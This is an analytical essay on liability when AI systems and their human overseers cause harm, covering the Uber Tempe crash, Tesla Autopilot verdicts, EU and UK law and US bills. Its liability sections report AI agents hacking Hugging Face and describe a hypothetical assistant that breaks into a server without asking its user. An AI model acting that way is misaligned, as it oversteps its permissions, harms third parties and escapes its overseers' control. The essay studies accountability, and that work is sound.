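| 1.5 | Detects an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around it | Still looking down |
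| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and suppresses braking for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages when the driver takes over | Turns the steering wheel |

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people who cross away from a crosswalk. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. Uber had added the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The driver got no warning when the delay began. She braked 0.7 seconds after the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

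Vasquez had been looking down for about a third of the time the car was moving, nearly 11 minutes in all. Her phone's records showed that it was streaming a television show. Her lawyers later said the show was playing on a personal phone on the passenger seat while she looked at a messaging program for Uber staff on her work phone, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

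The investigators also found many failings at Uber. The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever the car drove itself, because both companies thought it and Uber's self-driving system would interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk across the road. Its braking avoided hitting her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. Uber had a camera pointed at its drivers but rarely checked the recordings. It had also cut the crew from two people to one, less than five months before the crash, and the unit running the tests had no separate safety division or formal safety plan, Fortune (2019) reported.

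Even so, the NTSB named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's failings as contributing factors. It concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or to hit her less hard. A rough calculation supports this. The car was travelling at about 45 mph and was 243 feet from the point of impact 3.9 seconds beforehand. If the driver had seen Herzberg then and taken 1.5 seconds to react, the car would have covered about 100 feet before she braked and about 75 feet under hard braking, stopping some 70 feet short. In the dark, the car's video shows Herzberg only two seconds before the impact, but investigators who went to the site at the same time of night could see considerably further than the camera had.

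The NTSB does not assign blame, and federal law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages. Elish notes that within days of the crash, the Tempe police chief told a reporter that Uber would probably not be at fault and that police might seek charges against the driver. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide and declined to charge the company. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame for sending her out without a second employee. The prosecutor replied that she had "one job and one job only". Uber had settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks of the crash, on undisclosed terms.

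So the company paid money and its employee received a criminal conviction. She deserved some blame, because she could have looked up. But the changes Uber made after the crash, none of which Vasquez could have made, show how much was outside her control. Uber put a second person back in the car, began monitoring drivers' attention in real time, kept Volvo's emergency braking on and changed the software to keep track of an object's past locations.

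### The captain of the USS John McCain

The collision of the destroyer USS John McCain is a harder case. The helmsmen might have prevented it by looking more closely at the small type on their navigation display, as Vasquez might have prevented the crash in Tempe by watching the road. But unlike Vasquez, they were attending to their work, trying to steer the ship with a display that someone else had made hard to read. The operators at Three Mile Island were in a similar position.

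The Navy charged the captain with homicide, and he later pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of dereliction of duty. Unlike Vasquez, he had real authority. Navies have long held captains answerable for whatever happens aboard, and a captain has some power over who steers and how well they know the equipment. It is fair to ask him why his crew misread the display. A homicide charge goes much further, and it leaves out the people who designed the display and those who bought it.

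### What the overseer could have done

The scapegoat objection rests on the principle that it is wrong to blame people for failing to do what they could not do, which philosophers often shorten to "ought implies can". The principle excuses fewer people than it might seem to, because someone who was helpless at the critical moment may have had a choice earlier. For example, a drunk driver who cannot brake in time could have chosen not to drive.

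Vasquez cannot rely on the principle for those six seconds. It is less clear that she or anyone else could have watched the road closely for every minute of every shift. The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of "automation complacency", the loss of attention that occurs when people supervise a machine that rarely requires intervention. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and a company that depends on perfect attention over that many trips should expect lapses from any driver. That is a good reason to blame the company too, but it does not excuse a driver who, even by her own lawyers' account, was reading messages.

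If the bank's engineer reads a harmful change as carefully as anyone could and still cannot see what is wrong with it, this reply does not work against her. Defenders might then argue that she accepted the job, and her consent does carry some weight if she knew what she was agreeing to and could have refused. But she accepted when she caught 80% of harmful changes, and her agreement to answer for her mistakes hardly covers a job in which she catches only 10%. Even informed consent would justify making her bear a cost, as an insurer does, without showing that she had done anything wrong.

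Another reply, that her salary pays her for the risk, fails because fair pay would cost the bank more than the AI system saves. If she had to compensate borrowers for every harmful change she approved, then at a catch rate of 10% she would need at least $45 more per change, on average, to break even. The bank saves only $30 per change by using the system, so it would do better to switch it off than to pay her that much. The arrangement is profitable for the bank only if she or the borrowers bear losses without being paid for them.

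The bank could instead indemnify her by promising to pay any damages and legal costs she incurs. That would remove most of the financial unfairness, but the bank would then bear the $45, and she would be liable only in name. An employer also cannot serve probation for an employee or take over her criminal record. Pay and indemnity can therefore address a complaint about money even when no amount of attention would have helped, but neither gives anyone a reason to blame her.

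The strongest reply to the scapegoat argument is that the overseer could have refused to sign. An engineer who cannot tell whether a change is safe may still know that she cannot tell, and she can say so without any special insight into the AI system. If she approves the change anyway and lets the bank believe she has checked it, she has done something wrong that she could have avoided. This reply applies more strongly to a senior radiologist who can insist on more time than to a junior employee whom the bank would replace the next day.

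It also assumes that the overseer knows how little she catches. The engineer's catch rate fell gradually over several versions of the system, and the job didn't become impossible on any particular day. She sees only the faults she finds, so fewer catches could look to her like a safer system. The bank can measure her catch rate by planting faults. If it never does, she may have had no reason to refuse. If it does and keeps the results from her, the blame belongs to the people who read them and left her in the post.

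## The case for making builders and deployers liable

Many lawyers and legislators think that the developer and the bank should be liable for the harm the AI system does, whatever the engineer signed. The developer designed the system, the bank chose to use it on people's loans and left the engineer in her post to review it, and both organisations earn money from it. They can also prevent more of the harm than she can, and they can afford to pay for the harm they don't prevent.

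### Who can prevent the harm

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that liability should generally fall on whoever can avoid a harm most cheaply. With a catch rate of 10%, the engineer can do very little about the $45 that each change costs borrowers on average. Suppose the developer could test each change on copies of old loans for $10, and that this would save borrowers an average of $30 by cutting the loss to $15. Making the developer liable would give it a reason to pay for the test. The engineer couldn't run the test even if liability made her want to, because she has neither the tools nor the authority. The bank might have to spend $20 on the same test, because it would need to build tools that the developer already has, but it could also stop letting the system change anything that affects interest.

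Borrowers lose $450,000 on average over 10,000 changes. Few engineers could pay that, but a bank could pay it, insure against it or include it in the price of its loans.

Calabresi's reasoning sometimes favours holding the overseer liable instead of the organisation that built or deployed the system. Looking up a citation takes a lawyer five minutes and costs far less than building a chatbot that never invents a case. So the argument for moving liability away from the overseer is weak where she could easily have caught the error, and it becomes stronger as she loses the ability to check.

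That loss may already be common. Krishnan's *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (2026) reports that Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that studies AI companies' models, warned a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026 that AI agents do so much, so fast, that detailed human supervision is often impossible. He also warned that companies rely on other AI systems to monitor the agents. A bank and the AI developer, rather than the bank's engineer, choose those monitoring systems and decide how far to trust them.

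### Air Canada's chatbot

Courts can often hold a deployer liable without any new law. In 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It said he could buy a ticket at full price and claim the discount within 90 days. Moffatt bought the tickets, but the airline refused the refund because its actual policy did not allow later claims.

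Air Canada tried to escape liability before a small claims tribunal in British Columbia by arguing that its chatbot was a separate legal person. The tribunal found this argument "remarkable", according to The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?* In 2024 it ordered the airline to pay about C$812 in damages, interest and fees. Barnes Law's *AI Liability In Business Contracts* (2026) explains that the tribunal found negligent misrepresentation because the airline had not taken reasonable care to give customers accurate information. The correct policy appeared elsewhere on the website, but that did not excuse the chatbot's wrong answer.

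No employee had approved the chatbot's answer, so the tribunal looked at the airline's own duty to its customers. The bank's borrowers could likewise argue that the bank itself was careless with the changes it deployed, even if the engineer was not. This would be harder to prove than Moffatt's claim, because anyone could see that the chatbot was wrong by opening another page of the same website. A small claims tribunal's decision also does not bind other courts.

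American law can reach a similar result. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) notes that the Restatement, an influential summary of American agency law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it. A company therefore cannot claim its software acted on its own account. Nearly every state also has a statute under which a contract made by an "electronic agent" can bind a company even if no human reviewed it.

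### Tesla's share of the blame

In April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla through Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car ran through a T-junction at about 60 mph and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it had not designed the system for, and had encouraged them to trust it too much. Tesla blamed only the driver, McGee, who had overridden the car's speed control by keeping his foot on the accelerator. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It set compensatory damages at $129 million, of which Tesla owed about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company.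 In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict.

After the crash in Tempe, no court compared Uber's fault with Rafaela Vasquez's. The Miami jury had to compare a distracted driver's fault with a manufacturer's, and it found both at fault.

However, Tesla owed only its own share of the compensatory damages, and McGee had settled with the plaintiffs before the trial. Under this rule, a manufacturer pays less of those damages when a jury puts more of the blame on the driver. If the same rule applied to the lending software, a jury that blamed the engineer for approving a change would reduce what the developer owed, even though her review caught almost nothing.

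The evidence was also hard to get. Tesla said it could not find some of the data the car had recorded before the crash, but an expert for the plaintiffs recovered it.

### Proving a defect under EU law

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive deals with both problems. A manufacturer cannot reduce what it owes an injured person by showing that a third party, such as a distracted driver, contributed to the harm. Claimants can also ask a court to order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. Software counts as a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet, and the developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. The directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

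Suppose a hospital's diagnostic software misses a patient's cancer and nobody can explain why. The patient's claim against the developer would go roughly as follows.

1. She presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. The court can then order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as logs and test results, within limits that protect trade secrets.
2. If the developer does not disclose it, the court presumes that the software was defective. It presumes the same if the software broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
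3. If the developer does disclose the evidence, but technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, she has to show only that a defect is likely, or that a defect is likely to have caused her harm. The court then presumes what she could not prove.
4. The developer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

Under the directive's preamble, the injured person does not have to explain what about the AI system makes her case hard to prove. The difficulty of understanding how the system works therefore counts against the company that built it rather than her.

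Matthias thought that a manufacturer who could not predict a learning machine's behaviour could not justly be liable for it. The EU's legislators disagreed, and wrote in the preamble that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this behaviour causes. A developer also remains liable for defects that come from software updates under its control, even if the system was safe when it first went on sale. It may have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states can restrict that defence.

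The patient might still lose. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and one missed cancer does not prove a defect. Software that misses fewer cancers than doctors do might be as safe as anyone is entitled to expect.

The directive also does little about deployers. If the hospital used the software carelessly, the patient would have to bring an ordinary negligence claim against it under national law. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that the defendant's fault had led to the system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so that October. The proposal might have helped the bank's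 borrowers, because the Product Liability Directive does not cover their purely financial losses.

### Immunity for the person in the driving seat

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company answerable to the regulator for how a self-driving car drives, and protects the person in the driving seat, whom it calls the "user-in-charge". While the car drives itself, she commits no offence if it speeds, runs a red light or hits someone because of the way it drives. The company, known as the authorised self-driving entity, could be the car's manufacturer or the developer of its software. The regulator can fine the company or withdraw the car's authorisation. Injured people claim from the car's insurer under a 2018 Act, and the insurer can try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, including the manufacturer.

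The user-in-charge keeps some duties, such as having insurance and staying fit to take over. If the car signals her to take control, it must give her enough time to do so, and her immunity ends when that time runs out. The scheme is not yet fully in force, but the government has been aiming for the second half of 2027.

A car can qualify only if it can drive safely and legally with nobody monitoring the road. McGee's Tesla and the Uber test car in Tempe both depended on a person watching, so neither would have qualified. A company must therefore either claim that its car needs nobody watching and answer for the driving, or sell driver assistance that leaves the driver responsible. The bank avoids that choice by relying on an AI system whose changes nobody there can follow while still presenting the engineer's signature as a safeguard.

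### The AI Agent Accountability Act

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share code. On 1 October, US senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill that would make companies liable for hacking by their agents. Existing law is poorly suited to such incidents because the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits intentional access to a computer without permission, and the law firm Dickinson Wright points out that a company may not have known what its agent was doing.

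The trade publication MeriTalk describes different tests for operators and developers. An operator would be liable if it knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused damage or loss by hacking. A developer would face civil and criminal liability if it knew or had reason to know that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. The federal and state attorneys general could sue to stop either.

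The operator's test is odd if the recklessness has to be the agent's. In law, a reckless person usually knows of a serious risk and takes it anyway, and it is unclear how a court would establish that software had done so. Hawley's own description is easier to apply because it concerns the user's conduct. In an op-ed quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, he wrote that users would be liable when they deploy agents "in a reckless way".

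The developer's test suits systems that nobody can follow, because a court can examine a company's safeguards without reconstructing what the agent did. But it is still a test of fault, so a developer with reasonable safeguards could escape liability under Hawley's bill even if its agent shut down a hospital. That falls short of what Hawley told the Senate hearing, which was that AI companies should pay for faulty products as other manufacturers do. The bill also covers only hacking, so it would not help someone whose bank charged her the wrong interest. Hawley and the Democratic senator Dick Durbin introduced an earlier, broader bill, the AI LEAD Act, in 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and allow product liability claims against the companies behind them, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Hawley's office.

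The newer bill would keep personal liability. Murphy says it would force the heads of big AI companies to develop AI responsibly or face prison. Those executives can at least hold back an unsafe agent, which a reviewer at a bank cannot do.

Congress had not passed the bill when Dickinson Wright discussed it on 9 November. RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026), an opinion piece hostile to the idea, called the bill unlikely to make progress before this Congress ends. A nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology has already sued OpenAI under a Californian law against computer fraud, and Florida's attorney general has sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman.

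### Contracts that pass liability to the customer

While some legislators try to make AI companies liable, the companies' own contracts place much of the risk on their customers. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* make customers responsible for evaluating whether the system's outputs are appropriate for their use. An older version (Anthropic, 2024) added that nobody should rely on factual claims in the outputs "without independently checking their accuracy". Although a lawyer can check a list of citations, the bank's engineer cannot check most of the changes she reviews. A clause like this would therefore make the bank responsible for a check it cannot carry out.

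Anthropic's commercial terms also cap each side's total liability at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, according to *Limitation of Liability Cap*, an entry on ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms. If the bank paid its developer $100,000 a year under a similar cap, and faulty changes cost the bank $450,000 that year, it could recover at most $100,000.

Meta went further in commercial terms it drafted for 2026. Business customers would have been "solely responsible" for its AI features and their output, according to National Law Review's *Meta's New Commercial Terms*, although they see far less of how the model works than Meta does. Meta paused the terms in November before they took effect, according to Search Engine Journal's *Meta Pauses Its Updated Business And Ad Terms Due Nov. 20*. But the public outcry had been about another clause, allowing Meta to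 collect data from customers' websites, as Legal 500's *I Almost Told The Reporter There Was Nothing Here* (2026) recounts. Separate terms for Meta's AI business agents require customers to indemnify the company, the National Law Review reports. A shop whose agent misstated its refund policy might have to compensate the buyer and also pay Meta's legal costs.

Several American banks now use similar terms for third-party AI agents that their customers use. *Bankerna*, from the Swedish news site Realtid, reports that since 24 November 2026 Wells Fargo has treated an agent's instructions as the customer's own, even when the agent exceeds the customer's permission. The marketing professor Kacy Kim objected that consumers approve goals, not every click. TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* reports comparable changes at Citibank, which does not apply its new rule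 to its own AI tools.

Suppliers have a reasonable argument for some of this. They cannot know every way a customer will use a general-purpose system, and the customer can decide not to use it for anything important. Mondaq's *Spotlight On Agentic AI*, on contracts in the UK, explains that suppliers rarely guarantee an agent's outputs because the whole industry accepts that some will be wrong. They do owe reasonable care and skill in building the agent, unless the contract excludes it. This arrangement is fair between companies that understand the risk, but harder to defend when only the supplier has the information needed to judge it.

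A contract also binds only the people who agreed to it. The borrowers never accepted the developer's terms, so those terms cannot stop them from suing. Under the EU directive, a manufacturer cannot use a contract to limit its liability to an injured person. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act* has a separate title on "unconscionable liability limitations". A contract can still decide which company bears the loss in the end.

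The bank could also try to recover its loss from the engineer. In *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957), the House of Lords let an employer recover damages from a lorry driver whose carelessness had injured a colleague. British insurers later agreed not to use this rule against ordinary employees, and the rule would not apply to an engineer who had taken reasonable care. But the bank could still dismiss her, so making organisations liable protects overseers much better from lawsuits than from their employers.

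### Dogs, foxes and wolves

Three Harvard researchers, Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, propose to sort AI systems much as medieval English law sorted animals. Their scheme, described in Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, classifies a system by how dangerous it is and whether a person or organisation can answer for it.

| Category | Risk | Someone to answer for it? | Example |
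|---|---|---|---|
| Pomeranian | Low | Yes | A city's chatbot that advises small businesses |
| Pit bull | High | Yes | A system that helps decide which emergency patients to treat first |
| Fox | Low | No | An open-source language model that thousands of developers copy and modify |
| Wolf | High | No | Agents that earn money, write software and create more agents |

In the first example, which is real, New York City's MyCity chatbot told business owners that they could take a share of their workers' tips and serve cheese that a rat had nibbled. Nobody at City Hall had written those answers, but under the Harvard scheme the city would have to correct them and compensate anyone they harmed. Owners of "pit bulls" would face closer regulation. The researchers want governments to keep "wolves" away from anything dangerous, and Weinstock suggests that such agents carry digital "dog tags" that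 identify their owners and what the agents are allowed to do.

The scheme does not depend on anyone understanding a system's reasoning, so it is useful for systems that nobody understands. But owning a system is different from controlling it. Harvard Magazine presents the attack on Hugging Face as one version of the wolf scenario, even though everyone knows that OpenAI's agents carried it out. OpenAI had lost control of them but still owned them. English common law long held the keeper of a dangerous wild animal liable when it escaped and hurt someone, however carefully he had kept it. A similar rule for AI would make loss of control a reason to hold the developer liable, and only a system with no traceable owner would count as a wolf.

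### When many companies share one agent

An agent's owner may be hard to identify when several companies had a part in what it did. A working group convened by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a discussion paper on this problem in May 2026. An article on it in The Business Times, by a senior official at the government's technology agency, lists the companies that might be involved in one agent: those that built the model, the tools around it, the platform and the cloud service, and the business that deployed the agent. Each company controls only part of what happens.

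One example in the article is a personal assistant that has to sign its user up for a class at midnight. The server that holds her data is down for maintenance, so the assistant hacks it and thereby leaks other people's personal information. Its record shows that it would normally have asked her first, but it decided that she was asleep and the class might fill up. The people whose data leaked would have to show that some company owed them a duty of care, fell short of it and so caused the leak. They could hardly do this without the training data, logs and code, which the companies hold.

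The article explains that a defendant needs to have foreseen only the general kind of harm, not the exact way it came about. After the Hugging Face incident, a developer can hardly claim to be unaware that an agent might hack its way past an obstacle. The article's claim that nobody could have predicted the hack is therefore becoming harder to accept.

In *Quoine v B2C2*, a trading program made cryptocurrency deals at 250 times the market rate after a glitch, and the Singapore court looked at what the programmer had intended. This approach worked because the program always did exactly what its code specified, whereas an AI agent may do things that no programmer had in mind.

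Another solution is to make each of several companies liable for the whole loss and let them divide it among themselves. The EU directive does this where more than one company is liable for the same damage. The victim can then recover everything from whichever company can pay, without working out each company's share. The victim must still find one company that meets the conditions for liability, so the rule works best alongside the directive's presumptions.

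Liability without fault still gives a company a reason to test its agent, because testing prevents accidents the company would have to pay for. If testing halves the number of harmful acts, it roughly halves what the company has to pay. The Business Times' article overlooks this when it objects that a company that tested thoroughly would have the same exposure as one that did not, which would remove the incentive to test.

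### Innovation and open-weight models

RedState argues that heavy penalties would have a "chilling effect" on a technology in which the United States is competing with China. Other Republicans share the worry. Senator Joni Ernst said at the September hearing that the country must keep innovating and not fall behind.

Liability can stop companies from using AI, and sometimes it should, as when a system saves the bank $30 per change but costs borrowers $45. This deterrent effect is a stronger objection to liability when a system does more good than harm, because the company may have to pay for the harm without earning much from the good. A developer whose software finds a hundred cancers that doctors would have missed might collect only a modest fee, then owe millions for the few that the software missed and a doctor would have found. The case for limiting liability is strongest for systems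 like this one, and much weaker for an agent that breaks into other people's computers.

RedState also compares the Hawley-Murphy bill to making a car manufacturer pay when robbers use its car to get away. The comparison is fair for criminals who use AI as a tool, such as the Chinese hackers in the article's headline. But nobody outside OpenAI directed its agents to attack Hugging Face, so that case had no equivalent of the robbers.

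The comparison works better for open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained model so that anyone can download, modify and run it. The developer cannot recall the copies or see what people do with them. If it were liable for everything strangers did with modified versions, it would probably stop publishing. The EU directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a product it sells is liable for its defects. The Harvard researchers would hold the creator of an open model liable for deliberately sharing a malicious one or for extreme carelessness.

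These rules still leave someone to sue when a bank downloads an open model and uses it for loan decisions. They offer much less to the victim of an agent that an anonymous hobbyist runs at home, because the hobbyist may be impossible to find or unable to pay. For agents that nobody can trace to a person, Weinstock suggests industry-funded insurance pools or government compensation.

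## The case for delegating only what people can understand

Even if the developer and the bank had to pay for every harmful change, the bank could go on using a system that nobody there understands. Some people think that someone must always answer for what an AI system does, and that an organisation should delegate only as much work as that person can understand. They would say that when the engineer's catch rate fell to 10%, the bank should have returned to the older version or let the new one make only the changes she could still judge.

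### From accountability to a limit on delegation

The argument in *The limits of AI*, an essay on a personal blog, runs roughly as follows.

1. An AI system cannot be accountable. A lawsuit needs a lasting, unique defendant, but a model can have many identical copies, and its developer can retrain or replace it.
2. A person must therefore be accountable for whatever the system does.
3. That person has to understand the system well enough to notice when something is going wrong.
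4. One person can understand only so much.
5. There is therefore a limit to how much work an organisation can delegate to AI systems, however capable they become.

The writer calls this "a speed limit, not a stop sign", because better tools and monitoring allow one person to oversee more.

People already delegate much work that they cannot follow. The bank's chief executive probably cannot read its software, and even on the essay's view, managers do not need to know every detail. But when an engineer writes the software, the chief executive can rely on someone who understands it and can answer for it. If an AI system writes software that no engineer can follow, nobody at the bank can both understand it and answer for it.

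The third step is the weakest. The law can make people liable for things they do not understand, as it does under strict liability, so the step has to be a claim about what is wise or fair. The essay appeals mostly to self-interest, because an organisation risks lawsuits, regulation or closure if it runs a system it cannot answer for. Self-interest will not restrain a bank that saves $30 on each change while its borrowers bear the $45 loss.

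Fairness is a better reason. It seems wrong to blame the engineer for a fault that nobody could have seen, but also wrong to leave the borrowers with nobody to hold accountable. The bank can avoid both by not using the system. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) summarises Matthias's argument that society must either ban machines that nobody controls or accept that nobody is responsible for what they do. People who want to limit delegation choose the ban, at least until someone can follow the machine's work.

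Another option is to make the bank liable, which would compensate the borrowers and protect the engineer's reputation. Defenders of the limit have to explain why that is not enough. They can argue that money does not repair every harm, and that a bank that pays without knowing what went wrong may cause the same harm again.

### The five abilities in Article 14

EU law already contains part of this idea. The AI Act imposes special duties on "high-risk" systems, which include those that assess whether people are creditworthy. Suppose the bank also uses an AI system to score loan applicants, and a loan officer oversees it. The text that the European Commission publishes as *Article 14* requires the developer to supply the system in a way that gives her five abilities:

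- **Understanding its limits.** She must properly understand what the system can and cannot do, and be able to watch for anomalies. For example, she might need to know that its scores are unreliable for people who have recently moved to the country.
- **Resisting automation bias.** She must remain aware that people tend to rely too much on a machine's output.
- **Interpreting the output.** She must be able to read a score correctly, using whatever tools are available. If 20 means a 20% chance of default, she must not take it for a mark out of 20.
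- **Overriding it.** She must be able to disregard or reverse the output in any particular case, or decide not to use the system at all.
- **Stopping it.** She must be able to interrupt the system, with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state. In lending, that might mean that staff decide the remaining applications themselves.

A bank can let its loan officer override a score by adding a button, but she can use it well only if she knows which scores are wrong. Article 14 does not say how often she must be right or require her to follow the system's reasoning. The developer has to equip her to oversee the system only "as appropriate and proportionate", so it could argue that a more limited ability is enough.

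The second ability is weaker than it sounds, because someone can be aware of a bias and still have it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the law for concentrating on developers when the system's design and the setting in which people use it also cause the bias. If the bank gives the loan officer two minutes for each application, she will rely on the score whatever warning the developer puts on her screen. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* adds that the ability to oversee a system decays when the system works well. An officer who sees one bad score a year gets little practice at spotting them.

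Article 14 comes closest to strictly limiting delegation in its rule for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can waive this for police and border authorities. The rule is practical because people can compare two faces for themselves. A similar rule for the bank's software would require two engineers to confirm changes that neither can judge.

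### Competent people, from December 2027

*Article 26*, published by the European Commission, requires the bank, as deployer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. If nobody has the necessary competence, the bank cannot comply, so the Act would seem to forbid it from using the system. But the Act does not define how much competence is necessary, so the bank could argue that its officer needs to know only how often the system errs and when to switch it off.

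Article 26 also requires deployers to monitor a high-risk system and suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. They must then inform the developer and the authorities. Banks can meet the monitoring duty more easily than most deployers, because they satisfy it by following the internal governance rules in financial services law.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but a set of amendments known as the AI Omnibus, which came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those that score borrowers, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

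*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* predicts that contracts will settle whether human oversight is real until late 2027. A supplier could show that its overseers are competent by promising to pay the client if they fail, since that promise would be expensive for a supplier with incompetent overseers. If the client cannot always prove a failure, the promised payment has to exceed the client's loss. For example, a client who stands to lose $100,000 and can prove half of all failures needs a promise of $200,000 to break even on average. English courts will enforce a payment larger than the loss only if it is not out of all proportion to a legitimate interest. Andreas Bauer, who wrote the paper and runs a compliance firm, knows of no court that has recognised maintaining human skill as such an interest.

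The Act's duties also depend on a system's purpose, regardless of how hard its work is to follow. The list of high-risk uses is exhaustive and covers eight areas, including employment, education and essential services such as credit, but not software maintenance. The system that rewrites the bank's lending software would probably fall outside these duties, even though its mistakes cost borrowers money.

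### A signature does not lower the risk

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) would not let a developer escape the high-risk rules by adding a human reviewer. Human involvement "has no effect on the classification", because it does not change what the system is for. Hayes Solicitors' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidelines on High-Risk AI* gives the example of a tool that ranks job applicants, which stays high-risk even if a manager signs off on the person hired.

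Bauer reads the draft more narrowly, to mean that a reviewer who cannot in fact overturn the output does not change the classification. The Commission's general rule is stricter, and the system stays high-risk even if the reviewer has full power to overturn the output. That power matters later, when the bank has to show that its oversight meets Articles 14 and 26.

In one narrow case, human review can help a developer keep a system out of the high-risk class. The system must look for inconsistencies in decisions people have already made, and it must not replace or influence those decisions without "proper" human review. In its non-binding guidelines, the Commission takes "proper" to mean meaningful and comprehensive. The reviewer must consider the evidence behind the original decision as well as the system's result, and the system must show what the discrepancy is, not just that one exists.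 A reviewer who cannot assess that evidence could hardly meet this test. The Commission has left how to comply with the oversight duties to later guidance.

### Decisions made solely by machine

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an older law already in force, gives people a right under Article 22 not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include explicit consent, but the person can then demand that a human intervene and can contest the decision.

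In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for companies to avoid Article 22 by adding a token reviewer. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, which argued that it only calculated scores and that the bank made the decisions. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it, and in this case a poor score almost always led to a refusal. A bank employee who nearly always follows the score therefore does not take the process outside Article 22. The court did not say how often the employee would have to depart from the score to do so.

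In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer could demand an intelligible account of how the assessor had actually used the personal data to reach its result. A complicated formula would not be enough, but an explanation of how different data would have changed the result might be.

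This does not necessarily rule out systems that nobody understands, because a company can often produce such an explanation by changing one figure at a time and running the system again. It could tell an applicant that another €300 a month in income would have secured the loan, without knowing why the system set the threshold at that level. That is useful to the applicant, but the company may still be unable to say whether the threshold is right.

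### Vietnam and Malaysia

Some Asian governments are also writing human oversight into law. The World Economic Forum opinion article *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment* reports that Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, bans people from obstructing or disabling the mechanisms by which humans oversee and control AI. The article infers that an organisation might break the law merely by letting its staff's judgement decline. This inference is bold, because neglecting a skill is different from disabling a safeguard.

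The same article reports that Malaysia has proposed a right to human review by someone with the authority and competence to overrule the machine. This is closer to a limit on delegation, because a company could not provide the review if nobody were competent to overrule the system. It might then have to stop using the system for decisions covered by the right. As with the EU's Article 26, much would depend on what counts as competence.

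### A formal model of the person's role

Laws that call for "meaningful" or "effective" oversight do not specify how the person and the machine should work together. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) try to make this precise using the oracle machine, a concept from the theory of computation. An oracle machine is a computer that can put questions to an outside source and use the answers. In their model, that source is the overseer. They distinguish three main set-ups, which can be described using *x* for the input, *h* for the machine's calculation and *f* for the person's way of answering.

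| Set-up | How the output arises | A route planner |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | The output is *h(x)*, unless the person stops the process | Offers one route, which the driver accepts or rejects |
| Endpoint action | The output is *f(h(x))*: the machine prepares the material and the person's answer is final | Offers several routes, and the driver picks one |
| Involved interaction | The machine asks a question, uses the answer to work out the next one, and may repeat this many times | Asks when to travel, where to stop and what to avoid, and plans as it goes |

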